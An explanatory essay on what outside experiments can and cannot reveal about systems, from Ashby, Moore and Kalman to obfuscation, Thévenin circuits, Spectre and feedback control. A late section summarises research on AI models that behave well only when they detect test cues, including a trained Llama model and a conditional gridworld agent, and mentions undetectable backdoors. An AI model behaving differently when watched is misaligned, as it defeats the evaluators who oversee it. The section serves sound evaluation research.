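# Black-box and mechanistic understanding of complex systems: when the inside can be ignored and when it matters

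## What is a black-box model, and what does a mechanistic model add?

A black box is a system that people know only by what goes into it and what comes out. The phrase comes from electrical engineering, but biologists, economists, psychologists and computer scientists now use it for anything whose workings they cannot see or choose to ignore. A black-box model predicts a system's outputs from its inputs without describing what happens in between. A mechanistic model has parts that represent the system's parts, such as the gears in a gearbox or the channels in a nerve cell's membrane. Both kinds can predict well, but they differ in what else people can learn from them, how much work they take to build, and when they fail. The difference matters more in practice now that engineers produce some of their most capable systems by training them, without designing their inner workings.

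### The sealed box

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the black-box problem its classic statement in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals. The engineer may apply any voltage or shock to the inputs and observe the result at the outputs, and must work out as much as possible about the contents. In one real case Ashby had in mind, a secret bomb-sight had gone wrong, and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. A doctor testing the speech of a patient with brain damage faces much the same problem, as does a child learning that turning a handle moves a latch.

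Any real object has an unlimited number of possible inputs and outputs, so the engineer must first choose which inputs to vary and which outputs to record. The evidence is then a dated list of what was done and what happened, which Ashby called the protocol. For a box that has fallen from a flying saucer, the list might begin at 11.18 with a steady hum at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 the engineer pushes over a switch marked K and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 the engineer accidentally presses a button marked "!" and the box warms by 20°C. Ashby concluded that anyone studying the box can learn about it only by "re-coding the protocol".

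Re-coding means rearranging the list so that its regularities show. In Ashby's worked example, a box has two input settings, α and β, and four possible output readings, f, g, h and j. The seventeen successive observations, which begin αg, αj, αf, αf, αf, βf, βh, look jumbled. But when the experimenter looks up what came after each combination of setting and reading, it turns out that each combination was followed by only one reading.

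| Input setting | Next reading after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | never observed | h | f |

This table is a black-box model. It fits the record exactly but doesn't show what the box contains. It also has no entry for g with input β. The box showed g only once, at the start, with the input at α, and no entry in the table leads back to g, so the experimenter cannot return to it and try β. In Ashby's drastic example, an enemy mine explodes while being examined, and no input can restore its earlier state.

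### The pendulum, and what "state" means

Sorting the observations does not always give a single successor for each state. Suppose the box is a pendulum 40 cm long. Ashby's experimenter draws it 30° to one side, lets go and records the angle every quarter of a second, getting 30°, then 10°, then −24° on the far side. As a check, the experimenter releases the pendulum from 10° and finds it at +3° a quarter of a second later. The angle of 10° has now been followed by −24° once and +3° once, so no rule based on the angle alone can predict both results.

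The prediction fails because of the list of variables, not the instruments. Besides its angle, a pendulum has a mass, a temperature, an electrical conductivity and even some bacterial contamination, and nobody studies all of these. In practice, "the system" is a list of variables that someone has chosen, and the remedy for a failed prediction is to change the list. Adding the mass of the bob does not help, but adding the angular velocity (how fast the pendulum is swinging and in which direction) does.

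Elementary mechanics shows why. Write θ for the angle in degrees and v for the angular velocity in degrees per second. For small swings of this pendulum, the angle a quarter of a second later is roughly

0.33 θ + 0.19 v.

For a pendulum released from rest at 30°, v = 0 and the formula gives 10° as the next angle. When the pendulum passes through 10°, it is moving at about −140° per second, so the formula gives 3.3 − 26.6, or about −23°, close to the recorded −24°. If it is instead released from rest at 10°, it goes to 3°. A companion formula gives the new velocity, so the current angle and velocity together determine the next ones, and the two formulas can be applied repeatedly to predict later motion.

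The pendulum's state is its angle and velocity. A system's state is what it carries over from its past that, together with the next input, determines what it does next. Much ordinary science is a search for a missing piece of state. In Ashby's example, experiments on rats' diets gave inconsistent results until researchers identified vitamins.

An observer who cannot measure velocity can instead use the previous angle, as long as the pendulum swings freely. To predict the next angle, the observer multiplies the present angle by 0.65 and subtracts the previous one. If the pendulum was at 30° and is now at 10°, the prediction is 6.5 − 30, or −23.5°. Ashby argued more generally that when part of a predictable system is hidden, the system's history can often substitute for the hidden part. In his example, a friend's dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. This makes no sense to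 a visitor until the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months ago. An observer who could read the present condition of the dog's brain would not need that history. On this account, "memory" is partly a name for what the observer cannot see. History can make prediction possible, but it does not show the observer what inside the system physically preserves the effects of the past.

### What opening the box could refute

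Even a perfect protocol leaves most of the inside open. Ashby cites the mathematician Claude Shannon's demonstration that indefinitely many circuits of relays can produce any given behaviour. He also describes a pair of machines. In one, an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring while the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. The other is an electrical circuit with an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. The same form of equation governs both:

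a z″ + b z′ + c z = w

Here w is the input, z is the output, z′ is the rate at which the output changes and z″ is the rate at which z′ changes. In the wheel, the constants a, b and c come from its inertia, the friction of the liquid and the stiffness of the spring; in the circuit they come from the three electrical components. Match the constants, cover the middle of each machine, and no series of tests, however long, will tell them apart. (The mathematician Edward Moore proved a related limit on outside experiments in the same year.)

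A mechanistic model makes some claims about the inside of a system that the protocol leaves open, so it can be wrong in a way that a black-box model cannot. John Wentworth (2019), in *Gears vs Behavior*, turned this difference into a test. He imagines a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, and a competition to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's. Hundreds of teams fit algorithms to hundreds of thousands of readings, and the winning algorithm is very accurate. But a box with three gears can behave identically to a box with five. Neighbouring gears in a single chain turn in opposite directions, so with any odd number of gears the last turns the same way as the first, and the ratio of their speeds depends only on the sizes of those two. The winning algorithm fits both boxes and gives no reason to expect three gears rather than five.

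A model is mechanistic, or "gears-level" in Wentworth's terms, if it could predict all the visible behaviour correctly and still turn out to be wrong when someone opened the box. The claim "there are three gears in a row" meets that condition. The winning algorithm does not, because nothing anyone found inside the box could contradict it.

The condition applies to a model's content, whatever the source of its evidence. Wentworth gives the example of the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times in the nineteenth century and found small biases. A table of how often each face came up is a black-box model of a die. In 1979 E. T. Jaynes combined Wolf's record with everyday knowledge of dice: they are roughly cubes, the pips shift a little mass, and the maker's last cut is probably the hardest to get even. He found that two defects accounted for all the bias in the white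 die: a slightly short axis between the 3 and the 4, and a centre of mass that the pips had pushed off the middle. Anyone who found the die could check the axis with calipers. Jaynes inferred these defects without opening or measuring the die, but he needed his knowledge of dice as well as the record of rolls.

Knowing the mechanism helps when circumstances change. Suppose all the gearbox data came from people turning the crank by hand, and someone then attaches a motor that turns it faster than in any of the readings. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people fitted or tested a model and those in which they use it. The algorithm has no data at the new speed, but a person who knows the gears can work out what the wheel should do. Or suppose the box has a switch on top that disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever used it. The data can't show what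 the switch does, but someone who looks inside the box can see it immediately.

Throwing the switch is an intervention, which means that a person sets a variable instead of only observing its value. The distinction matters because two things can change together without one causing the other. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't make it rain. Many philosophers explain causation in terms of interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes the view that, roughly, one component causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. The philosopher James Woodward accordingly requires a model of a mechanism to do more than list parts. It must be possible to change how each part behaves separately from the rest. The model must also show how the overall output would vary as a result, which a table of crank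 and wheel readings cannot do.

Wentworth grants that black-box models can still predict extremely well when data is abundant and conditions are stable. Mechanistic models also usually take more work to build.

### Yes or no, or a matter of degree?

Wentworth treats "mechanistic" as a yes-or-no property because the first division into parts changes what a model can do. A method that treats the whole system as one unit works on any system. Once a model has even two parts, someone has to check that the division is real and that no hidden influence passes between them. After that, the model can predict how one part will respond when someone disturbs the other, even if nobody has tried it.

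Others see the difference between black-box and mechanistic models as a matter of degree. In *Is “gears-level” just a synonym for “mechanistic”?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant objected that a gear itself has plenty of black box in it. An older use of the term, described in the Alignment Forum's entry *gears level*, also fits this view better. It refers to a model whose variables are so tightly connected that it is hard to imagine one being different while the others stay the same, and models can have more or less of this property. Ashby had already taken the objection further and concluded that all real objects are black boxes. His example was a bicycle, which looks transparent because every link between pedal and wheel is visible, although nobody sees the forces between atoms that hold the metal together.

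Scientists explain a mechanism only down to a certain level of detail. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes how a nerve cell loses its resting charge. A spreading change of voltage repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein in the cell's membrane. The corkscrew turns, a pore opens, and sodium ions flow in. Molecular neurobiologists generally stop there, without going on to the quantum mechanics of chemical bonds. Machamer, Darden and Craver write that "bottoming out is relative", meaning that each field stops at parts it regards as unproblematic, and the stopping point can move.

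This disagreement is partly about words. Either opening the system could refute a model or it couldn't, but how much of the model an inspection could refute, and at what level of detail, is a matter of degree. A model that specifies three gears rules out less than one that specifies three gears with 20, 35 and 20 teeth. It is therefore useful to know how finely a mechanistic model describes the system's parts, and whether the question at hand requires more detail than that.

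Engineers who build models from measurements call them white-box, grey-box or black-box, depending on how much prior knowledge of the system's structure goes into them. A white-box model of a pendulum starts from Newton's laws and uses the measured length of the rod. A grey-box model takes the form of its equation from those laws but estimates the constants from recorded swings. A black-box model uses any formula that fits the recorded swings.

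### Access and understanding

White-box access means being able to read or change a system's internals. A person can have full access and still not understand the system, and neural networks are the clearest case.

A neural network is a program made up of many simple units in layers. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after a simple step such as replacing a negative total with zero. The numbers that the units compute for a particular input are the network's activations. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 1 has an activation of 5. Its activation changes with the input, while its weights stay the same. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It usually starts from random values and adjusts them slightly, over an enormous number of examples,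 until the outputs are good enough. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights.

A member of the public using a chatbot has black-box access: they can only supply inputs and observe outputs. The network's owner can read every weight, record every activation and redo the arithmetic behind any answer. That still does not tell the owner why the network gave a particular answer or, without running it, how it will respond to a new kind of question. Strictly speaking, the complete list of weights and the rules for combining them form a mechanistic model, but its smallest parts are single multiplications, and the owner's questions are about behavior on a much larger scale.

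Ashby saw the same difficulty in astronomy. A beginner who wants to know what a cluster of 20,000 stars will do may ask for the path of every star. The answer would fill many volumes with numerical tables, and the beginner would then realize that they really wanted to know whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread into a disc. Ashby also used a car tyre to show that looking at the parts can mislead. When the car is travelling at 50 miles an hour, the part of the tyre touching the road is momentarily at rest and the part at the top is moving at 100, so neither gives the speed of the whole tyre.

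Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain what a network computes from its weights and activations, therefore need tools that examine many numbers together. A common one is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activations. A researcher might feed a network a thousand sentences, half about the past and half about the future, record the activations in one layer, and train the probe to separate the two groups. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, those activations carry information about past and future. But the network may not use that information, just as a barometer reading can predict rain without causing it. To find out, the researcher has to change the activations that the probe relies on and see whether the network's output changes too.

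## What can experiments from the outside establish?

An experiment from the outside establishes what a system did under the conditions tested. To predict what it will do under other conditions, or to infer what it contains, the experimenter has to assume something about the inside. Edward Moore worked out how much such experiments leave undetermined for the simplest systems that have a state, and control engineers found the same limit in continuous systems a few years later. The argument has since returned in a dispute over whether tests can show that a language model is safe.

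### Another machine would have passed the same test

Moore's paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), is about what engineers now call finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each input, such as the press of a button, produces an output and moves the machine to its next state, and the current state and the input together determine both. (Moore let the output depend on the state alone, which makes no difference to the argument.)

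His second theorem is that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell the two apart.

If the original machine has n states and the experiment lasts k presses, the proof builds the other machine from k+1 copies of those states, arranged in rows, for n(k+1) states in all. The new machine starts in the top row. Each press leads to the same state as in the original, but one row further down, until the machine reaches the bottom row and stays there. Its outputs match the original's in every row except the bottom one, where every press produces a wrong output. The two machines therefore behave identically for k presses and differ on the next. One more press would expose this machine, but the experimenter still couldn't rule out a similar one with n(k+2) states. Using many copies of the machine or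 restarting it between trials doesn't help, because the same argument applies with k as the length of the longest trial.

A lecture on digital circuits from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons, 0 and 1, and a light. Someone experiments for an hour and finds that 0 turns the light off and 1 turns it on. A two-state machine would behave this way, but so would a slightly larger machine that goes wrong only when someone presses 1 four times in a row. Random pressing would produce four 1s in a row after 30 presses on average, but people don't press at random, and few would press a button four times after seeing that the second press did nothing.

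### What a limit on the number of states is worth

Moore's substitute machine needs extra states, so it helps to know the maximum number of states the machine being tested could have. If the experimenter knows that this maximum is K and can restart the machine at will, trying every sequence of K presses will take it through every reachable state. As the MIT lecturer explains, this works because the machine can get to each of those states in fewer than K presses.

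Visiting every state is not quite enough to identify the machine, though. A light with one button and at most two states might go off, on, off, on with successive presses, or it might go off, then on, and stay on. These two versions match for two presses and differ on the third. In general, if two machines with at most K states each respond identically to every sequence of 2K − 1 presses, they respond identically to every sequence of any length.

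If the two-button light has at most five states, that means trying 2⁹ = 512 sequences of nine presses, which takes about an hour and a quarter at one press a second. If it has at most 20 states, that means trying 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, sequences of 39 presses.

Better-designed experiments cannot always reduce the number of trials needed. For example, a two-button lock might open only after one particular sequence of 30 presses and show nothing until then. The lock only has to track how much of the code has been entered correctly, so it needs just 31 states, which fit in five bits of memory. But there are 2³⁰ possible codes, about 1.07 billion, and each failed attempt rules out only one. Trying them all at one per second would take 34 years, whereas someone who took the back off the lock could read the code from the wiring.

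Real devices have far more memory than the lock. One kilobyte allows up to 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits, so a ceiling that comes from the size of the memory is useless in practice. Testers who expect to learn much from a few thousand trials are relying on something stronger, such as the knowledge that nobody has built a long code into the device. That is a belief about the inside. (Testers who want only to show that failures are rare have a different, statistical problem.)

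### States that make no difference

Suppose a light has five states because it counts presses of button 1 up to four, but does nothing with the count. It responds to every possible sequence of button presses exactly as the two-state light does, so no outside experiment could reveal the counter.

Moore showed that nothing else has to stay hidden in a machine of known size, as long as some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other. Merging all the states that no experiment can tell apart gives the machine's reduced form, the smallest machine with the same behaviour. Each kind of behaviour has only one reduced form, apart from the labels on the states. Ashby's box did not meet Moore's condition, because no sequence of inputs led back to the reading g.

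For many purposes the reduced form is enough. An engineer choosing between the two lights can treat them as interchangeable and buy the smaller one, which is cheaper. Someone investigating how the device was made needs more. The reduced form also falls short if the list of outputs omits something relevant. The counting light has more circuitry and draws a little more current, so if the current matters, it belongs on the list, and the two machines are no longer equivalent.

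### A hidden state that grows

In a continuous system, hidden structure can do harm before anything shows at the output. Engineers often summarise such a system by its transfer function, a formula that gives the output for any input when the system starts at rest. It applies to linear systems, in which twice the input produces twice the output and the effects of separate inputs add up. The formula is a ratio of two polynomials in a symbol s, and multiplying by s stands for taking a rate of change. With input u and output y, the transfer function 1/(s+1) stands for the equation

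y′ + y = u.

The transfer function 1/(s+1) represents the equation y′ + y = u, where u is the input and y is the output. Once the input stops, y decays as e^(−t). With 1/(s−1), which represents y′ − y = u, any remaining output grows as e^t. Engineers therefore look at the values of s that make the denominator zero, because a negative value corresponds to a part of the response that decays and a positive value to a part that grows without bound.

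Now connect two units in series, the first with transfer function 1/(s−1) and the second with (s−1)/(s+1). The transfer function of the whole is their product:

(s−1) / ((s−1)(s+1)) = 1/(s+1).

The unstable factor has cancelled, and the system looks as though it settles down. But write x for the signal that passes from the first unit to the second, and the equations are

x′ = x + u
y′ = −y + u.

The second unit exactly cancels the effect of x on the output, so x does not appear in the equation for y. Suppose the input is off and a disturbance leaves x at one millionth. Then x grows as e^t, reaching 1 after about 13.8 units of time and passing 480 after 20. The output changes by at most one millionth, and that change fades.

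The control theorist Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, described what happens when a hidden part of a system can grow without limit and the system is simulated on an analog computer, a machine whose voltages obey the equations under study. Electrical noise disturbs the hidden part, which then grows unnoticed as long as the circuits respond linearly. Eventually a voltage exceeds the linear range and the computer stops working. Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* include a hidden state that grows as e^(100t), fast enough to go from a millionth to 1 in 0.14 units of time.

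The transfer function is 1/(s+1) whichever unit comes first, but the order determines whether the instability shows in the output. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the second unit cancels an unstable part of the first, the output does not show it, whereas if the first unit cancels an unstable part of the second, the input cannot reach it. With the units swapped, then, anyone watching the output would see the growth but could not use the input to control it.

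Kalman called part of a system controllable if the input can affect it, and observable if it affects the output. He proved that every linear system of this general kind divides into at most four parts, according to which of these properties each part has.

| | Shows in the output | Does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Input can affect it | the part that outside experiments identify | can run away unseen, like x above |
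| Input cannot affect it | visible if it is active, but beyond control | neither visible nor controllable |

Friedland, in *Controllability and Observability*, works through a system with four states, one in each box, whose transfer function is again just 1/(s+1). Kalman's main theorem shows that this always happens. If each input of a system at rest is given a very short, sharp pulse, the recorded outputs determine the part that is both controllable and observable, up to a change of coordinates, but contain no information about the rest. Kalman remarked that his theorem and Moore's result on reduced forms concern "the same abstract facts" in different mathematical settings.

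A set of pulses is enough for Kalman's systems, because a linear system's response to any input is a sum of scaled and delayed responses to pulses. Moore's systems may need billions of trials. Assuming linearity, like assuming a maximum number of states for the light, makes it possible to predict the system's response to any input from a limited number of experiments. But linearity is also an assumption about the inside, and it can stop being true, as it did for the overloaded computer.

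Even when a system has no hidden parts, outside data can fail to show whether it is stable. Kalman noted that if a system's constants change over time, a stable system and an unstable one can have the same response to pulses. How often the experimenter takes readings also matters. Ashby's 40 cm pendulum swings back and forth in about 1.27 seconds, so someone who read its angle once every 1.27 seconds would get the same number each time and might conclude that it was standing still.

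Engineers made these mistakes in practice. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed "numerous inaccurate stability analyses" on transfer functions that left out part of a system's behaviour. Kalman complained that engineers often had the missing information at the start, in a model derived from physics with all its states, and lost it when they converted the model into transfer functions and cancelled the common factors.

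### Programs that cannot be sealed

In the lock example, opening the box saves 34 years of trials. A software company might want to deny its customers that advantage by scrambling a program so that reading the code reveals no more than running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues (2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can do this for every program. For some programs, anyone who has a working version of the code, however scrambled, can learn something that nobody could feasibly learn by running it.

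The construction uses two long random strings, a and b, and two programs. Program C returns b when given a, and zero for every other input. Program D takes the text of another program as input, runs it on a, and outputs yes if the result is b. Anyone who has the code of both can feed C's text to D and get yes. Scrambling C makes no difference, because the scrambled version must still return b when given a.

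If C is replaced by a program Z that returns zero for every input, a person with the code can tell the difference by feeding Z to D, which answers no. A person who can only run the programs has no code to give D, and sees zeros from both C and Z unless they guess one of the secret strings. If the strings are 100 bits long, each guess has about one chance in 10³⁰ of success. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program.

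C and D are contrived, but the limit also applies to programs that people use. A weaker kind of scrambling aims only to hide which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) showed that if this weaker kind is possible for all programs, then the stronger kind fails for broad families, including every family of pseudo-random functions, the keyed functions behind much of cryptography. In one version of their result, the attacker has some extra information, which may depend on the family but not on the particular program.

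So for some programs, code is strictly better evidence than behaviour. But someone who reads a given program won't necessarily learn what they wanted to know. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) showed that whoever trains a model can, in theory, plant behaviour in it that no feasible test would detect.

### Can tests show that a language model is aligned?

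Developers call a model aligned if it keeps to the goals and limits they intended, in all situations and not only in those they tried. They judge this largely by testing. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argued that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot establish it. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Evaluators see the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
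- A model can vary its behaviour according to some cue that tends to go with testing, such as a standard safety notice at the top of the prompt.
- At least two different possible models behave identically in every tested interaction and differently in some others.

The conclusion follows because if two models would do the same thing in every tested interaction, any score computed from those interactions is the same for both. The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and Moore gave the reason to believe it, which is that a double of this kind exists in a system with enough capacity. The argument holds even without the cue. The faulty light, for example, responds to how many times someone has pressed a button, so it would go wrong whether or not anyone was running an experiment.

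A cue that a model is being tested can change where its failures occur. A large sample of ordinary conversations will show the model's faults at roughly the rate users meet them, if the faults are scattered among such conversations. But if the faults appear only when the signs of a test are missing, another million tests with the same signs will not reveal them.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without falling into lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in testing, but they are there only half the time in use. A careful version of the agent avoids lava with or without guardrails, while a conditional version takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky short cut when it doesn't. In 100,000 simulated test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional one 0.008%. In use, the careful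 agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional one 48.4%. An evaluator who thought to remove the guardrails would have caught the problem immediately, but there may always be another cue that nobody has thought of.

Making tests more realistic limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and real use, and Santos-Grueiro derives a formula for that limit. Suppose an interaction is equally likely to be a test or real use, and let I be the information that the model's observations carry about which it is. The probability of any given behaviour can then differ between testing and use by at most √(2I), with I measured in nats. If I is 0.005 nats, which is less than a hundredth of a bit, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Unmistakable signs carry one bit, or 0.69 nats, and the formula then allows any difference at all. Even 10 points is a large difference if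 the behaviour must never happen. Evaluators also can't establish that I is small just by looking for telltale signs and finding none, because the model may detect signs that they missed.

To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro built one from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. It was trained on about 1,500 examples to print the label REFUSE when the prompt opened with a notice that the model was being evaluated, and COMPLY when the notice indicated ordinary use. On new prompts it chose the right label every time. But it had learned to respond to the notices' particular wording rather than to recognise a test, so when Santos-Grueiro reworded them, it was right in only 459 of 2,880 cases. In two thirds of all cases it printed no valid label, and in all but one of the rest it printed REFUSE.

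The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model that behaves conditionally. Santos-Grueiro takes this as an answer to people who expect training to favour simpler, unconditional behaviour, but it is only a partial answer, because the trainer rewarded the conditional behaviour directly. How often models learn such behaviour when nobody trains for it is an empirical question that the theorem does not address. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good behaviour under test implies deception, or that testing is useless.

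People rely on bridges and drugs even though finite tests cannot identify how either will behave in all circumstances, so a sceptic could object that the theorem proves too much. But engineers also know a good deal about what steel can do, which rules out a bridge that holds for a thousand lorries and then collapses under a bicycle. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests could in principle identify a model from a sufficiently restricted class, such as models that cannot represent their context. Nobody has a comparable restriction for large language models, which are useful precisely because they respond to context. The lack of such a restriction seems to me the strongest part of the case, and it does not depend on the theorem.

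Santos-Grueiro proposes that evaluators record a model's activations as well as its answers. Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, and a model that checks for a test notice has to process the notice somewhere. Moore's substitute machine, for example, moves down one row with every press, so a person who could read its state would see it changing steadily while its outputs were still perfect. They would also have to recognise the movement as a countdown. Two harmless networks trained from different random weights will differ inside as well, so a difference means little until someone knows what it does.

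The weights provide more information than the activations, because they determine what the model will do with every input. An owner who has the weights has enough information in Moore's sense but lacks a way to understand it. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current interpretability tools can provide guarantees, and researchers are still testing them on models deliberately trained to hide something.

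Santos-Grueiro nevertheless concludes that interpretability is a "necessary component" of the solution, which is more than the theorem supports. The theorem doesn't apply if any of its assumptions is false, and developers can also make the first one false by limiting the interactions a system can have. The owner of the two-button light could add a circuit that returns it to its starting state after every third press. Eight sequences would then cover everything the light can do, and a fault that needs four presses would never appear, provided the reset fully clears the state.

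## When can an engineer ignore what is inside?

Engineers routinely use circuits, software and engines they have never opened, even though external experiments cannot identify everything inside them. This usually does no harm, because the answers engineers need don't depend on the details those experiments miss. Problems arise when engineers keep using the same model for a new question whose answer does depend on those details.

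### A circuit that two numbers can replace

Electrical engineers can ignore the inside of a circuit when Thévenin's theorem applies to it. The theorem covers any network of voltage sources and resistors, however large, with two terminals for connecting something else. For anything connected to those terminals, one voltage source in series with one resistor will behave exactly like the whole network. Hermann von Helmholtz published the result in 1853, when he wanted to relate the electrical properties of animal tissue to the currents he could measure outside it. Léon Charles Thévenin, a French telegraph engineer, found it independently thirty years later.

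For example, a 12-volt supply might be connected across two 4-kilohm (kΩ) resistors in series, with one terminal at the midpoint between the resistors and the other at the negative end of the supply. With nothing attached, the equal resistors split the voltage equally, so a meter across the terminals reads 6 V. If a wire joins the terminals, the current bypasses the resistor between them, and the other resistor limits it to 12 V ÷ 4 kΩ = 3 milliamps (mA). A 6 V source behind a 2 kΩ resistor would give the same two readings and, by the theorem, it would match the real circuit for every other load too.

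Suppose the load is 2 kΩ. In the equivalent circuit, 6 V is applied across two 2 kΩ resistors in series, one of which is the load, so the load gets half of that, 3 V. In the real circuit, the load is in parallel with the lower 4 kΩ resistor, and together they act like a single 1.33 kΩ resistor. That is a quarter of the total resistance of 5.33 kΩ, so the load gets a quarter of 12 V, which is again 3 V.

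The two circuits do not give off the same amount of heat, though.

| Connected to the terminals | Voltage at the terminals, both circuits | Heat inside the real circuit | Heat inside the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 V | 18 mW | 0 |
| 2 kΩ load | 3 V | 22.5 mW | 4.5 mW |
| A wire | 0 V | 36 mW | 18 mW |

With nothing attached, the real supply still pushes 1.5 mA through its two resistors and gives off 18 mW, while no current flows in the equivalent. If the 12 V came from a battery holding 1,500 milliamp-hours, the real circuit would drain it in about six weeks without powering anything. An engineer couldn't work out the 18 mW from measurements at the terminals, because a 24 V supply across resistors of 8 kΩ and 2.67 kΩ can also look like 6 V behind 2 kΩ, and it gives off 54 mW when idle.

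An engineer can therefore choose a load without the circuit diagram, but needs the diagram to choose a battery. What an engineer can ignore depends on the question, because the substitution is exact at the terminals but gives wrong answers about heat. Even at the terminals, the theorem holds only while the components behave linearly. If a resistor gets hot enough for its resistance to change, the heat that the engineer ignored will also affect the voltage.

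### Interfaces, and what they leave out

Software engineers deliberately hide the inner workings of a program's parts. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed dividing a large program into modules, each of which hides one design decision that might later change. He called this information hiding. For example, the module that stores a company's customer records might keep them in order of surname or in order of arrival. Other modules can retrieve a record by name but have no access to the order, so the programmer in charge can change it without anyone else having to rewrite their code.

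An engineer can ignore the inside of a program only if everyone agrees on what stays visible. Cunningham, in *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas*, points out that most programmers would describe an interface as a list of commands with their inputs and outputs. Parnas defined it more broadly, as everything each programmer has to assume about the other's program to show that their own is correct. Suppose a programmer reorders the customer records in a way that makes some searches slower. Every answer is still right, but another program may stop working because its programmer relied on an unwritten assumption that answers would arrive within a hundredth of a second.

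A processor's interface is its instruction set, such as x86 or RISC-V, which lists the instructions a program can use and defines how each one changes the memory and registers (the processor's small stores of numbers) that programs can access. It does not define how long an instruction takes, so chip designers can make processors faster without breaking old programs.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that this omission could expose secrets. A value from main memory may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. Instead of waiting for it, a fast processor predicts which way the program will go and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, the processor restores its registers to their earlier values and the program continues. Engineers had assumed that wrong predictions therefore did not matter for security. But the abandoned work may have copied data into the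 cache, a small, fast memory for recently used values, and the processor does not undo that. Reading from a location in the cache takes less time, so a program that times its reads can learn something about the abandoned work. Kocher and colleagues used this to read data that should have been private.

*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) described the problem in terms that recall Moore's machines. Many internal states of a processor correspond to a single state that programs are supposed to see. A processor is correct if the visible states follow one another as the instruction set specifies, and it can meet that standard even when its hidden state depends on a secret. Because the hidden state affects speed, anyone who can time the processor may be able to infer the secret. Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked at Google, concluded that these were design flaws that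 experts had overlooked for decades, rather than bugs in particular chips. In the Chrome browser, they stopped relying on the programming language to keep data private and instead put the data in separate processes, which the operating system keeps apart.

Programmers cannot rely on studying the inside of every processor to protect secrets, because manufacturers do not publish enough detail and the next model may be different. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes adding a contract to the instruction set that states what each instruction may reveal. In one example, a processor takes 32 cycles for any division except division by 0 or 1, which takes one cycle. The contract states that the divisor may leak. A programmer who keeps secrets out of divisors can again ignore the circuit, and the chip's designers can make any change that does not reveal more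 than the contract allows.

According to *Granite* (2026), the cryptographic library OpenSSL included code that looked secure only because the analysis did not account for arithmetic whose timing varies. A contract also protects only against the measurements its designers considered. Attackers have recovered secret keys from a device's power consumption and from the noise it makes, and a contract about timing would not cover either.

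### How feedback makes up for a crude model

Thévenin's equivalent must match the original circuit's behavior at the terminals exactly, because nothing corrects its errors. A feedback controller can work with a much less accurate model, because it measures the result, compares it with the intended one and acts to reduce the difference.

Skogestad (2009), in *Feedback*, gives the example of an amplifier that Harold Black proposed for telephone lines in 1927. Engineers at the Bell laboratory were struggling to build an amplifier with an accurate gain, the factor by which it multiplies a signal. Black's solution was to take an inaccurate amplifier with far more gain than necessary and subtract a fixed fraction of its output from its input. If the amplifier's own gain is G and the fraction is K, the overall gain is

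G / (1 + GK).

When GK is much larger than 1, the overall gain is close to 1/K, whatever the value of G. With K = 0.1, the overall gain is 9.99 when G is 10,000 and 9.98 when G falls to 5,000. Without feedback, halving G would have halved the output.

A car's cruise control works on the same principle. It measures the speed and adjusts the fuel according to the present and accumulated past error. In simulations from Caltech's *Cruise control*, the car reaches the chosen speed within about five seconds even when its mass varies by a factor of three, as it might with more passengers or a trailer.

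Skogestad compared feedback with a controller that measures a disturbance and uses a model to calculate the correction in advance. If the system responds half as strongly as the model predicts, the correction removes only half of the disturbance. If it responds twice as strongly, the error is as large as with no control, but in the opposite direction. The same changes hardly affected the feedback controller.

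Feedback still requires some knowledge of the system. The engineer has to know which way the output will move when the input changes, since a heater that switches on when the room is too hot will make things worse. The engineer also has to know roughly how long the delay is. Suppose a shower is set 10° too cold, and every few seconds the person in it changes the setting by as many degrees as the water feels wrong. If the water responds at once, one adjustment is enough. If the water they feel lags two adjustments behind the tap, they keep turning up the heat after the setting is correct. The setting rises to 20° too hot, then falls to 30° too cold, and the swings keep growing. Skogestad's feedback controller, designed to respond in about one second, worked with a delay of one second, began to oscillate at two and became unstable at three. Delay had much less effect on the controller that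 calculated its correction in advance.

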